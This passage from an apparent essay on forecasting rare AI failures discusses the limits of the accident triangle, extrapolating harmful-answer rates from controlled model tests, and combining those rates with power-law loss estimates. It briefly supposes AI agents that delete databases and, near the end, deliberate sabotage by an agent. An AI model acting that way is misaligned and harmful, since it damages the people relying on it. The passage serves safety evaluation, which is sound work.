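Even if the ratio is exactly right, preventing minor accidents need not prevent deaths in proportion, although many managers also read the ratio as a claim that it will. Suppose 80 of a factory's 100 minor injuries are cuts from packing knives, which never kill anyone, and the other 20 are falls from ladders. Safer knives that prevented all the cuts would reduce minor injuries by 80% and leave the number of deaths unchanged.

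The standard example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. Injuries such as slips and cuts provide little information about the pressure in a distillation tower, but an independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe.

The triangle still has some predictive value. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 U.S. mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death. Part of that link could come from general carelessness at badly run sites. Bellamy (2015) found in Dutch accident reports that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varies widely by hazard, so minor accidents mainly help predict deaths from the same hazard. An AI team has the same reason to keep a chatbot's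 wrong answers out of a forecast for agents that can delete databases, and to be wary of concluding that destructive failures have become less likely when easy-to-fix incidents disappear.

### Forecasts from controlled tests

A developer can test a model as often as it likes instead of waiting for incidents. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that each query in a small test produces a harmful answer, then extrapolate to the most dangerous query in a much larger set. They need to extrapolate because the most dangerous of 100,000 queries lies roughly at the top hundred-thousandth of the distribution, while a test of 1,000 queries reaches only to about the top thousandth.

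To extend the tail, they convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Under this fit, the share of queries with a probability of at least p is proportional to (−ln p)^k, where the fit determines k. This is another power law, with 1/(−ln p) as the size.

Suppose that, of 1,000 test queries, the worst has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the tenth worst has a one-in-a-billion chance. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 20.7, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the worst query's −ln p by 1.5. For 100,000 queries, two more such steps give 13.8/1.5² = 6.1. The worst query would then draw a harmful answer about once in every 460 attempts, even though the model looked almost perfectly safe in testing.

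Such a forecast is sensitive to the few worst test queries. If the worst one had a chance of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast would fall from 1 in 460 to about 1 in 17,000. Fitting more than two points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Even so, most of the misuse forecasts in the study came within a factor of ten of the truth, a much better record than anyone has shown for incident slopes.

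Controlled tests avoid several weaknesses of incident records. Nobody has to notice or report a failure, and the developer knows exactly how many queries it ran and can hold the model fixed. Most importantly, the developer can check a forecast within days by running the larger number of queries that the forecast covers. The closest earlier work, by Wu and Hilton (2024), was narrower. According to Jones and colleagues, it estimated the chance that a model would produce one specific token in response to artificially generated prompts.

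The test is still limited because real users and attackers may send different kinds of queries. An agent's risk also depends on its permissions and on what happened earlier in a long task, which a single query doesn't capture. The agent therefore needs new tests when it gets a new permission.

Because the tests forecast how often a behaviour occurs and the incident slope how much harm follows, a team could in principle multiply the two:

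destructive failures per year = runs per year × chance of the behaviour per run × share of cases with a loss of X or more.

If a company's agents complete 100 million runs a year and tests put the chance of a harmful action at 1 in 2 million per run, the company should expect 50 harmful actions a year. If each causes a loss above the threshold and the loss sizes follow a power law with α = 2.5, a loss of a thousand times the threshold is again expected about once in 630 years. A tenfold error in the test forecast would change this to 63 or 6,300 years, a smaller range than uncertainty in the slope alone produces.

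The multiplication assumes that the harmful actions found in tests cause losses of the same sizes as the incidents used to fit the slope, which may not be true. Most recorded incidents are probably ordinary mistakes, while the rarest behaviours in a test could include deliberate sabotage, which might typically cause far larger losses. In that case the product would be too low even if both factors were correct.
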